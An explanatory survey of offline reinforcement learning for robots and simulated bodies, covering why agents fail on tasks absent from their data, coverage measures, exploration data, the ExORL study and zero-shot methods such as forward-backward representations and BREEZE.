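# Why offline-trained embodied agents fail at tasks missing from their data, and how far exploration data helps

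## Offline training and what it means for a task to be missing from the data

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In offline training, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset, with no new interaction with the environment.

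Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem in a form that later work has largely kept. The learner receives a fixed set of transitions, each containing a state of the environment, the action an earlier policy took there, the next state and a reward. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions. The learner must produce the best policy it can from this data, and the policy is first really tested when it controls the agent's body. Roboticists accept this restriction because trials on a machine take time and can be dangerous, and because recordings from old tasks may be reusable for new ones.

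A robot arm might be trained offline on a few thousand trajectories in which it wipes the front of a kitchen cabinet, opens the drawer underneath and moves cups on the worktop. It could then fail when asked to open the cabinet door, as a simulated kitchen robot did on new tasks in the GenRL experiments. Why do agents trained offline fail at tasks missing from their data? And can exploration data, collected by an agent that seeks novelty or variety and has no task, supply what is missing?

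### Learning from a fixed dataset

Behaviour cloning trains a neural network policy to output the action that followed each observation in the data. The method needs no reward, and it suits demonstrations, which are trajectories in which a competent person or agent performs the wanted behaviour. Its errors are known to compound. A small slip takes the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy is less reliable and makes further slips. Levine and colleagues quantify this with a 2011 result. If the policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, and a task lasts H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of errors grows as H²ε. If the agent could visit new states with its own policy and receive the correct action for each, the bound would grow only as Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 10 errors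 offline and 0.1 with fresh data.

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset and a reward to find a policy that may be better than the ones that produced the data. Most methods estimate an action value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts well from then on. The estimate for a recorded step is the reward at that step plus the slightly discounted value of the best action in the next state. A reward at the end of a trajectory therefore affects the estimates for the earlier steps that led to it. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimated value.

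A world model is a learned predictor of what the agent will observe after an action. Engineers can train a policy inside the model or use it to test a plan before the agent acts. Chen, Chi and colleagues note one advantage in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026): a model can be used for new tasks without further interaction. However, its predictions about actions missing from the data are still extrapolations.

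A new task also needs a new reward. Relabelling means computing that reward for every step of existing data. For the cabinet, a program might read the door's angle in each frame and award a point whenever it exceeds 60 degrees. If the door stays shut in every frame, every step earns zero, so the rewards carry no information about how to open it.

### Four senses of "missing"

People call a task missing from a dataset in at least four situations, and a learner's prospects differ greatly between them.

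Sometimes the data contain the behaviour but not a label for it. For example, a robot arm may have opened a door fully while an operator was tidying up, but the dataset describes that trajectory only as "clear the worktop". Relabelling identifies the door opening, and the task is then an ordinary one with a solution already in the data.

Other datasets contain all the parts of a task, but in separate trajectories. One trajectory shows the arm moving to the handle, gripping it and letting go. Another starts with the gripper on the handle and shows the door swinging open. Stitching combines parts of different trajectories into a behaviour that no single trajectory contains in full. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot that has experience making one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without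 new data. Stitching is possible in principle because values spread backward from one trajectory to another through a shared state, which in the cabinet example is the gripper on the handle. Plain behaviour cloning has no such mechanism. Tests on the OGBench benchmark measure how well current methods stitch.

The behaviour may also appear only in poor form. For example, the arm may jerk the door, often lose its grip, and get it open on one attempt in five. Behaviour cloning copies the jerks along with everything else, whereas offline reinforcement learning can favour the attempts that worked. For small deterministic environments, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that a learner restricted to recorded actions will match or outperform the policy that collected the data, from any state in the data.

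The hardest case is when the data lack a key transition, a step without which nobody can complete the task, such as the door leaving its frame. No trajectory shows the door moving, and the size of the dataset does not make up for that. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a three-state example in which the log has many samples of every state-action pair except two, which never appear. Levine and colleagues wrote of this problem that "there is nothing that we can do to address this challenge", and assumed from there on that the data cover the rewarding regions. Much of the later theory makes some version of this assumption.

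### Two worlds that fit the same data

A simple proof shows that no offline method can make up for a task missing from the data. Suppose nobody pulled or pushed the cabinet door while the data was being collected. The dataset is then compatible with two worlds. In one, pulling opens the door and pushing does nothing, and in the other the reverse is true. The worlds differ only in the results of actions that never occur in the data, so the dataset is equally probable in both. A learner is a procedure that turns a dataset into a policy, so it returns the same policy in both worlds or, if the procedure involves chance, the same mixture of policies.

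Let p be the probability that this policy pulls. If the arm gets one attempt, it succeeds with probability p where pulling works and at most 1 − p where pushing works. A policy that pulls 90 percent of the time therefore opens the door 90 percent of the time where pulling works, but at most 10 percent of the time where pushing works. A policy that chooses between the two with equal probability succeeds 50 percent of the time in each case. The two success rates add up to at most one, so the lower one is at most one half. A larger network or a million more trajectories of wiping and drawer-opening would not change this limit.

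The limit of one attempt matters because an arm that can pull, detect that nothing has moved, and then push will open the door in either world. That arm gets the missing information during use rather than from its data. Trying again also won't work if the wrong action jams the door.

When opening takes several unrecorded steps, a learner's guaranteed chance of success falls quickly with the number of steps. Suppose there are k possible actions at each of H steps, only one sequence works, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. Then kᴴ possible worlds fit the data, one for each sequence. The learner's success rates across these worlds add up to at most one, so in the worst of them its success rate is at most 1/kᴴ. For a child-proof latch with four possible moves at each of five steps, this limit is 1 in 1,024.

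*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the same structure, which theorists call a combination lock, to study how many episodes, or complete runs, a designer needs if the collecting policy must be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the environment. With A actions, S states, episodes of H steps and a tolerated shortfall in reward of ε, the worst case requires on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes. The best fixed policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Even when the starting policy is nearly optimal, improving on it can still take exponentially many episodes.

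A collector that remembers which moves advanced the mechanism needs far fewer runs than one that moves at random. Random moves complete the whole sequence about once in 1,024 runs on the five-step latch, and about once in a million on a ten-step latch. With memory, each failed run rules out one move at one step, so the collector needs at most 16 runs for the five-step latch and 31 for the ten-step one. The theoretical case for exploration data is therefore a case for directed exploration, because the advantage comes from using earlier observations to choose later actions.

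Other proofs extend the two-worlds idea to more complex settings. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) constructs environments that differ almost entirely in states and actions outside the data, and shows that any algorithm has great difficulty telling them apart. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a limit on every offline learner that imitates an expert, using a family of environments built from many copies of a small one, each in one of two modes.

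### Knowledge that links unseen steps to seen ones

The argument bounds performance in the worse of two worlds, but it doesn't establish how often each world occurs. Data on similar objects can help estimate that. Suppose the arm's dataset also covers 100 other doors with the same kind of handle, and 95 of them opened when pulled. A policy that pulls should then open about 95 percent of new doors of that kind. Its worst case is unchanged, since it still fails on a door that needs a push, but the data show that such doors are rare. An agent can therefore succeed at a task missing from its data if something connects the unseen step to steps it has seen, and if that connection holds for the object in front of it.

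Such knowledge works for objects that move in familiar ways, but it is not enough when an object's appearance doesn't show how it moves. *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (Buchanan, Röfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict from an object's three-dimensional shape how its movable part will travel. Networks of this kind learn from simulated household objects, and their predictions carry over to real refrigerators because refrigerator doors mostly work alike. The experiments also included a cabinet with four doors that look identical when closed but open in completely different ways, one of them by sliding. The robot starts from the visual prediction and revises it using the forces and joint positions it measures as it begins to move the door. It opened all four doors, and across the hardware experiments it succeeded in 75 percent of autonomous attempts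 on unknown objects. *FlowBotHD* (2024) handles the same ambiguity, a closed door that might need a push, a pull or a slide, with a network that represents several possibilities at once and uses the history of observations to choose between them. Both systems resolve the ambiguity with information they get after contact.

Theorists state the linking knowledge as assumptions about structure. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, sorts the known results by what they assume about structure and about the data. In a linear environment, for example, a short list of features describes each combination of state and action, and the probabilities of what happens next are a linear function of those features. Two doors with the same features then behave alike, so pulling one gives evidence about the other. If the trajectories also cover what the best policy does, an offline learner needs only a manageable number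 of samples. If we assume only that the features can express the value of every policy, then even data that span all the features do not make the problem tractable, although they would in ordinary supervised learning.

The designer has to supply such an assumption because the data cannot confirm it for cases outside them. The four doors look identical but do not all move the same way, so the natural assumption that doors that look alike move alike is false. The camera images give no sign of this difference.

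### Extrapolation error and conservative methods

A neural network returns a value for any action, even one unlike anything in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues called the resulting mistake extrapolation error, in which the network assigns unrealistic values to combinations of state and action absent from the data. Suppose the arm must now fetch a cup from inside the cabinet, which also has a narrow opening at the side. In this invented example, the value of an action is the probability that the arm gets the cup.

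| Action | Times in the data | True value | Estimated value | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach through the side opening | 300 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Tap the door | 200 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Pull the handle | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −∞ |
| Push the door | 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | −∞ |

A policy that follows the estimated values pushes the door and gets no reward. This can happen even if estimates for unseen actions are not too high on average, because choosing the maximum picks out whichever of them is too high. In a longer task, the inflated value also spreads back to earlier steps. Offline training never corrects the error. An agent that could still interact would push, find the door shut and lower its estimate, so optimistic errors can help it by encouraging exploration.

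Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated one-legged hopper with DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control. They tried three datasets. The first held all the experience of an agent that had acted for a million steps with heavy random noise, which gave the data variety. The second was the growing record of an agent that was learning at the same time, which the offline learner shared step by step. The third held a million steps from a trained expert. On all three, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. On the expert's data, it soon came to prefer actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

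More data of the same kind does not always fix this. In a minimal example from Chen and colleagues, one action has an average reward of 1 and the other an average reward of 0. The better action accounts for all but one of N samples, and each observed reward carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that chooses the action with the higher observed average will choose the worse one at least 7.5 percent of the time, however large N becomes, because the added samples are all of the better action and don't reduce the noise in the single sample of the other.

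The usual fix is to stay close to the recorded actions. BCQ, an algorithm proposed by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data for each state, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Other methods subtract a penalty that is larger where there is less data, a principle known as pessimism. For a single-step choice, Chen and colleagues use the penalty √(2 ln(4A/δ)/n), where A is the number of actions, n is how often the action appears in the data, and δ is an accepted probability of error. The last column of the table applies this penalty with A = 4 and δ = 0.1. The arm now reaches through the side opening and gets the cup 60 percent of the time, whereas before it never got the cup.

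The conservative learner also never pulls the handle, which would work 90 percent of the time. The penalty depends on how often an action occurs in the data, and neither pulling nor pushing occurs at all, so it suppresses the good action along with the bad one. When a task's key transition is missing from the data, a conservative learner therefore avoids the step it needs. The standard tests partly hid this problem. Xiao and colleagues examined the benchmarks of 2021 and found that the promising results almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Methods that stay close to the data do well in that setting.

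Some newer work drops explicit conservatism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a probability distribution over the world models that fit the data, instead of guarding against the worst of them, and proves that its requirements on the data are never stricter than those of the worst-case approach. In the cabinet example, such a method can use the knowledge that most doors with handles open by pulling. If it starts with pull and push equally probable, the data don't change those probabilities, and the two-worlds limit applies to it as to any other learner.

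### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how much of the states and actions that a task needs appears in the dataset. In 2020 Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. A year later *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced a measure that has since become standard in the theory, the single-policy concentrability coefficient:

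C = max over all (s, a) of p(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here p(s, a) is the share of its time that the best policy for the task spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting somewhat less. The denominator μ(s, a) is the share of that same state-action pair in the distribution the data come from. C is the ratio at the step that is scarcest in the data relative to how often the best policy takes it.

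C is never below 1. At exactly 1, the data have the same distribution as the best policy's own behaviour, and copying them is a reasonable plan. If the best policy spends 2 percent of its time pulling the handle, and pulls make up 0.01 percent of the data, C is at least 200. If the data contain no pulls because the collecting policy never makes any, C is infinite. Chen and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner that builds a model of the environment needs about S·C/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, where S is the number of states, γ the discount on later rewards and ε the tolerated shortfall. Doubling C therefore doubles the data needed, and no method can improve on this bound in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

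The coefficient C depends on both the dataset and the task. The same recordings might give a C of 3 for opening the drawer and an infinite C for opening the door, so calling a dataset good or bad makes little sense without naming a task. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that C can't be calculated from the data alone, because it depends on the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

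Someone who gathers data before knowing the task would want the ratio to stay small for every possible policy. This is called all-policy coverage, and it is hard to achieve. Che notes that even data spread evenly over all states and actions achieve it only with a coefficient that grows with the number of states. It is still the goal of collecting exploration data. An agent that explores can construct coverage, whereas offline coverage is, in the words of *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, "inherited, not constructed".

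### Exploring without a task

An exploring agent receives no reward from outside, so its designers give it an intrinsic reward, one that it computes for itself, for example for reaching states it predicts badly. A widely used version comes from Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. The agent trains several world models, five in their experiments, to predict the next state. Each starts from different random settings and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward for an action is the variance of their predictions:

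r(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

K is the number of models, fₖ(s, a) is the prediction of model k, and f̄(s, a) is the average of all the predictions. Suppose the five models predict the angle of the cabinet door after a pull as 0, 0, 10, 40 and 50 degrees. The average is 20, the squared differences from it are 400, 400, 100, 400 and 900, and the reward is their mean, 440. For a light tap, which the arm has made hundreds of times, the predictions are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 degrees, and the reward is only 0.8, so the arm pulls. After enough pulls, all five models predict nearly the same angle, the reward for pulling falls towards zero, and the agent tries other actions. The pulls remain in the dataset, so an offline learner can use them later.

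Rewarding disagreement has an advantage over the older idea of rewarding prediction error when outcomes are random. If a loose door comes to rest at 0 or 10 degrees with equal probability, all five models learn to predict the average, 5 degrees, and their disagreement vanishes. The squared error stays at 25 however often the agent tries, so an agent rewarded for error would keep moving the door indefinitely.

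The method can also overlook things the agent hasn't learned, because disagreement between models is only a proxy for ignorance. Pathak and colleagues expect the models to agree about unseen states that resemble familiar ones, which saves effort when the states really are similar. But on a cabinet with four identical-looking doors, models trained on one door could make the same wrong prediction about another, and the agent would then have little reason to try it.

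Data of this kind comes with a theoretical guarantee in environments small enough to list every state. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores, collecting trajectories without seeing any reward. It then stops interacting with the environment, receives a reward function, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the dataset alone.

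To cover the environment, their algorithm sets up an artificial task for each state and each step of the episode, with a reward only for being in that state at that step. A standard learning method finds policies for each task. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from the collection and stores the trajectories. The algorithm counts the transitions to estimate a model of the environment, and a planner uses the model to find a policy for any reward function it is given. With high probability, about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes suffice for every reward function at once, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

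The guarantee covers every state that some policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. For these states, the coverage ratio is at most 2SAH under any policy. The algorithm may neglect the other states because they can add almost nothing to any policy's reward. A latch that random movement would almost never open is still covered if some sequence of moves opens it reliably.

Preparing for every possible reward takes roughly S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, showed that when the environment's dynamics may vary from step to step, any method needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. An algorithm from 2021 already achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. If the designers can name a moderately sized set of possible rewards in advance, the extra factor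 of S disappears.

Even the best possible figure is large. With 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a tolerated shortfall of 0.2 out of a possible total of 10, the formula gives 40 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. This is the worst case over all environments of that size, and most cabinets need fewer. But a robot with a camera and continuously moving joints has no finite list of states, so its exploration data can cover only a small part of what might happen. An offline learner has to generalise to the rest.

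## ExORL: learning walking tasks from data collected without any task

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tried reward-free exploration on simulated bodies with continuously moving joints, where no theorem guaranteed that it would work. They released the datasets from their framework, ExORL (exploratory data for offline reinforcement learning), and researchers still use them to test new methods in 2026. Before ExORL, researchers had mostly tested offline learners on the same task used to collect the data, so the tests showed little about tasks missing from the data.

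### Collect, relabel, learn

An ExORL experiment begins with an agent that explores without external reward for a fixed number of steps, usually one million over 1,000 episodes. The dataset keeps every transition, including the early ones, which Yarats and colleagues found important for later learning. They compared nine exploration methods. One moves at random, and the other eight use intrinsic rewards and fall into three families according to what they reward.

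| Family | Collectors | What earns the intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | ICM, Disagreement, RND | Reaching states that a learned model predicts badly |
| Data-based | APT, ProtoRL | Reaching states far from those already visited |
| Competence-based | DIAYN, SMM, APS | Performing a set of skills that differ from one another |

Disagreement compares the predictions of five models. ICM uses the prediction error of a single model. RND trains one network to match the output of another with fixed random weights, and the match is poor in states the agent has rarely visited. DIAYN trains the agent on 16 skills and rewards a skill when a classifier can identify it from the state.

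ExORL then relabels the data with each task's reward, so one dataset from the walker, a simulated two-legged body, can be used to learn standing, walking, running and flipping. The walker's rewards are dense, meaning they give partial credit. A single lurch forward with the torso upright gets some walking reward, even if no trajectory shows a competent walk.

A learner then trains on the relabelled data for 500,000 updates and controls the body in ten test episodes. Yarats and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds for each of five learners:

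- Behaviour cloning serves as a simple baseline.
- CRR copies only those recorded actions that its value estimates favour.
- CQL lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data.
- TD3+BC maximises estimated value but pays a cost for departing from the recorded actions.
- TD3 maximises estimated value with no such safeguard, because its designers meant it for agents that keep interacting with their environment.

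### Exploration data against the record of one task

For their main comparison, Yarats and colleagues trained plain TD3 to stand, walk, run and flip on each of two walker datasets. One was the full training record of a TD3 agent learning to stand, and the other came from ProtoRL exploring with no task. Scores were 106 percent higher on the exploration data, on average across the four tasks. The standing data was good enough for standing but not for the other three tasks. It had poor coverage of the states in which a walker strides or turns over.

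The 106 percent figure depends partly on the choice of learner. Plain TD3 suits exploration data, but TD3+BC was the strongest learner on task-specific data, so picking the best learner for each dataset would narrow the gap. The failure to transfer did not depend on that choice, since neither TD3+BC nor behaviour cloning got strong results on new tasks from the task-specific data.

Agents trained on a single exploration dataset nearly solved standing and walking but fell further short of the optimum at running. The cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, also stayed well short of the best known running performance, probably because the collectors spent too little time in the high-speed states where the reward is large. Fast running is a small part of what a body with six motors can do, and the collectors were not rewarded for it.

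Yarats and colleagues also trained data-collecting agents on the sum of a task reward and ProtoRL's intrinsic (curiosity) reward, with mixed results. Data from a walker that learned to stand this way were good enough for learning to walk, but data from a cheetah that learned to run forwards were not good enough for learning to run backwards. A walker has to stand before it can walk, so the useful states overlap, while a cheetah running forwards visits few of the states it needs for running backwards.

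Mixing finished datasets worked better. The researchers kept the total at one million transitions and varied the share that came from exploration. With 25 percent exploration data and 75 percent task-specific data, plain TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with exploration data alone. A small share of exploration data also helped on the original task, bringing plain TD3 up to the level TD3+BC reached on purely task-specific data. This may be the study's most practical result for a laboratory that already has task recordings, since it suggests that adding a modest amount of exploration data can supply most of the missing coverage.

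Walking and running scores also rose for every collector as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. DIAYN's data were best at small sizes and ICM's at large ones. On running, the gains began to level off by 10 million transitions, before any policy was optimal. Scores from random data also improved steadily with size, which Yarats and colleagues took as a sign that walking is not a hard exploration problem, one that requires finding a rare sequence of moves.

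### Why copying fails on exploration data

Behaviour cloning did badly on the exploration data. A walker in the same posture may have kicked forward in one episode and dropped to its knees in the next, because the agent collecting the data was seeking novelty. A policy that imitates this data reproduces the exploration. Relabelling the data with task rewards cannot help, because cloning ignores rewards.

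Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ABI*, measured how much of the loss comes from the copying. They trained a network to copy short sequences of actions from ExORL datasets, and it averaged 58 points out of a possible 1,000 across four simulated bodies. Without changing the network, they then added a critic, a model trained on the same recordings that scores proposed action sequences for whatever task is set. Picking the best of 16 proposals from the network at each step raised the average to about 573. Adjusting the proposals towards higher scores before choosing raised it to 655. So the copying network could already propose most of the useful actions but couldn't tell them from the rest.

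The success of plain TD3 is more surprising. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that an older online algorithm failed offline because of extrapolation error, even on data full of random noise. Yet TD3 usually beat CRR, CQL and TD3+BC on exploration data, though all three have safeguards against that error. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data make extrapolation less severe and create more opportunities for stitching. If the data contain many different actions in similar states, they are more likely to include a transition that corrects a falsely high value. Algorithms with these safeguards also stay near the recorded actions, which were chosen for reasons unrelated to the task.

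One reason to discount this result somewhat is that the researchers tuned the offline learners' settings on task-specific data, the record of an agent learning to run. The amount of caution that suits such data may be too much for exploration data, so the comparison doesn't show that every form of caution hurts.

### The arm that explored too far

The Jaco arm, a simulated robot arm, was an exception. Its task was to move its hand to a target position, and random actions produced better data for this than any of the eight curiosity methods. Yarats and colleagues put this down to over-exploration. The agents trained with the curiosity methods drove the arm into positions outside the workspace, where there was no reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position and so closer to the targets.

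Here, new states were often not useful ones, because an arm can take up a huge number of configurations that no task needs, and an intrinsic reward for novelty encourages it to visit them all. Novelty is a better guide for the walker, since many unusual states of its legs and torso also occur in some movement task. ExORL also provides only limited evidence about handling objects, because reaching requires the arm to move only itself. Yarats and colleagues left harder manipulation to future work, and the CEE-US experiments studied it with a curiosity-driven robot arm and blocks.

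### One training run for every reward

ExORL's learners must train again for each new reward, which took about two hours per task. Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains once on data without rewards and then produces a policy for any new reward without further training. Most work on ExORL datasets since 2022 uses this approach, and much of it builds on forward-backward (FB) representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021).

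FB starts from a forecast of where the agent will go. Take a state s, an action a and a policy. The successor measure M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′, with later visits counting for less. The forecast does not involve a reward. Once somebody supplies a reward r, the value of the action follows by multiplication:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′

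A complete table of forecasts for every state, action and policy would be impossibly large, so FB compresses it into two neural networks that output short lists of numbers. The forward network F takes the state, the action and a task code z, which identifies the policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its output as a summary of the expected future trajectories. The backward network B takes a state s′ and summarises the possible routes to it. Their product approximates the forecast:

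M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the dataset that s′ makes up. Substituting this product into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′). The sum on the right is an average over the dataset, and it depends only on the reward. FB uses this average as the task code:

z = average of r(s′) B(s′) over states in the dataset

The value of an action is then simply F(s, a, z)·z, and the policy for the task picks the action with the highest value.

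Suppose a walker has only three states, lying, standing and walking, and each makes up a third of the data. Let B be (3, 0, 0) for lying, (0, 3, 0) for standing and (0, 0, 3) for walking. Let F be (1, 3, 6) for swinging a leg and (0, 8, 2) for keeping still, and suppose for simplicity that these forecasts are the same for every task. A reward of 1 for walking gives z = (0, 0, 1), so swinging the leg is worth 6, keeping still is worth 2, and the walker swings its leg. Switching to a standing task requires only a new average to get z, with no training. A reward of 1 for standing gives z = (0, 1, 0), so swinging the leg is worth 3, keeping still is worth 8, and the walker keeps still.

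Training has no reward to work from, so the algorithm draws task codes at random. Half come from a bell-shaped distribution, and half are the B output of a random recorded state, which roughly represents the task of reaching that state. For each code, the algorithm trains the networks on recorded transitions so that the visits they predict after an action equal the visit to the next state plus the slightly discounted visits they predict from there. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the approximation were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for every reward. In practice, F and B each output perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, which preserve the broad pattern of a reward but blur its fine detail. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared FB with many alternatives and found that it performed best overall.

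FB is limited by its data. If no recorded state earns the new reward, z is zero. FB is also subject to extrapolation error, because its forecasts depend on actions that its own policies choose.

### Tasks inside and outside the dataset

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, tested whether exploration data are the best preparation for unknown tasks. For each of four simulated bodies, they compared exploration data from RND with a mixed-task dataset, which pooled everything that separate agents did while each learned one of a few standard tasks. They then tested FB on these standard tasks and on 15 new ones, such as a cheetah's headstand and a walker's cartwheel.

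They also tried a more cautious version, FB-AW. Its policy learns by copying recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated value. The average scores below are out of roughly 1,000. No agent had practised any task in the exploration data, so "practised" there is only a label for the same set of tasks.

| Body and tasks | Plain FB, exploration data | Plain FB, mixed-task data | FB-AW, exploration data | FB-AW, mixed-task data |
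|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, practised | 489 | 618 | 424 | 749 |
| Cheetah, new | 638 | 541 | 572 | 661 |
| Quadruped, practised | 564 | 433 | 539 | 809 |
| Quadruped, new | 424 | 268 | 356 | 539 |
| Walker, practised | 682 | 607 | 542 | 849 |
| Walker, new | 422 | 397 | 331 | 609 |
| Humanoid, practised | none | 7 | none | 597 |
| Humanoid, new | none | 58 | none | 436 |

Mixed-task data with the cautious learner gives the highest score in every row, including the rows for tasks that no agent had practised. This qualifies ExORL's result, because although data collected while learning one task transfers poorly, pooled data from learning several tasks can beat pure exploration data even on new tasks.

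However, the learner had to suit the data. In the tables from Cetin and colleagues, plain FB scores lower on mixed-task data than on exploration data in five of the six averages for the cheetah, quadruped and walker, although they write that mixed-task data gave better models whatever the algorithm. On exploration data, FB-AW does worse than plain FB in all six averages. Yarats and colleagues had found the same pattern with ordinary offline learners.

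New tasks usually score lower than practised ones, but missing data are not the only cause. On the walker, new tasks score 240 points lower with FB-AW on mixed-task data and 260 points lower with plain FB on exploration data, which gave no task an advantage. The new tasks are probably harder, or their rewards harder to collect. The cheetah gives clearer evidence that practice matters. Its new tasks score 88 points below the practised ones with FB-AW on mixed-task data, but 149 points above them with plain FB on exploration data.

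For the cheetah, mixed-task data helped on a task that resembled the practised ones, which were walking and running in both directions. On "march", which means advancing at a constant pace, FB-AW with mixed-task data scored 898, while plain FB with exploration data scored 561. On standing upright on the back leg, which looks nothing like running, FB-AW scored 419 and plain FB scored 781 with the same datasets.

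The humanoid has no scores for exploration data because RND explored too little of what that body can do. Even ordinary training on a single task, with its reward supplied, failed on the RND dataset. A humanoid that moves without a goal mostly falls over, so the dataset covers walking poorly. The humanoid did learn from the mixed-task data, but only with the cautious learner.

### Better algorithms on the same data

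Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that FB's forecasts could be badly wrong. When trained on exploration data, FB often predicted negative numbers of future visits, which are impossible, and others of enormous size. Their system, BREEZE, estimates future value only from actions that appear in the data. It also uses larger networks for F and B, and a diffusion policy, which is a generative network that proposes several actions. BREEZE then picks the one with the highest value. They ran the same methods on data from four ExORL collectors, so the effect of the algorithm can be compared with the effect of the data.

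| Body and method | RND data | APS data | ProtoRL data | DIAYN data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, FB | 661 | 517 | 650 | 338 |
| Walker, BREEZE | 693 | 637 | 663 | 463 |
| Quadruped, FB | 671 | 668 | 222 | 562 |
| Quadruped, BREEZE | 725 | 698 | 389 | 666 |
| Jaco arm, FB | 32 | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Jaco arm, BREEZE | 84 | 132 | 74 | 78 |

For the walker and the quadruped, the choice of data collector matters more than the upgrade from FB to BREEZE. BREEZE scores 13 to 125 points higher than FB on the walker and 30 to 167 points higher on the quadruped, while changing the collector shifts BREEZE's own score by up to 230 points on the walker and 336 on the quadruped. A good collector is also hard to choose in advance, since ProtoRL's data are among the best for the walker and by far the worst for the quadruped. For the Jaco arm, the upgrade matters more than the collector, as BREEZE scores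 more than twice as high on its worst arm dataset as FB does on its best.

These scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods would do strictly offline, because they come from the best point of each training run, which the researchers found by testing in the environment. BREEZE also held up better than FB with little data. With 100,000 transitions drawn at random from the walker's RND dataset, BREEZE scored 525 and FB scored 264.

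BREEZE also revises one of ExORL's conclusions. It keeps its policy close to recorded actions, as CRR and TD3+BC do, yet beats plain FB on exploration data. It worked best with a setting at the less cautious end of the range, where its value estimates come close to those of the best recorded action. Cetin and colleagues had already found a similar result on the Jaco arm, where FB-AW scored 72 on RND data, compared with 33 for plain FB. They raised FB-AW's score to about 83 by computing the task code in stages, so that a rough location for the target determines which finer features the code uses next. Staying close to recorded actions can therefore help on exploration data if the learner can still favor the best of them.

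Algorithms had more room to improve when agents worked from camera images. In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict its own compressed description of future states, under many different policies, instead of the states themselves. When agents received exact joint positions and speeds, TD-JEPA averaged 661 across four ExORL bodies, close to FB's 648. When they received only images, TD-JEPA averaged 629 and FB 456. Some of the apparent progress in this field comes from careful tuning. When Bagatella and colleagues gave every method the same network design and tuning effort, two older methods scored 1.3 and 2.4 times as high on images as they had in earlier papers.

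A larger gain on exact states came from adding one line of code. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) changes how TD-JEPA turns a new reward into a task code. TD-JEPA fits the reward as a weighted sum of 50 learned features. If only a few features are relevant to the reward, the others pick up chance correlations, and the predicted reward spreads over states far from the goal. The added line penalises weighted sums that use many features. It raised the average score on the ExORL bodies from 661 to 714, with the largest gain on the quadruped, from 691 to 801. On OGBench, whose recordings cover less of each environment, success rose from 38.0 to 48.4 percent. The new version beat TD-JEPA in all 13 domains, but it succeeded in only 6.4 percent of attempts at tasks with two blocks.

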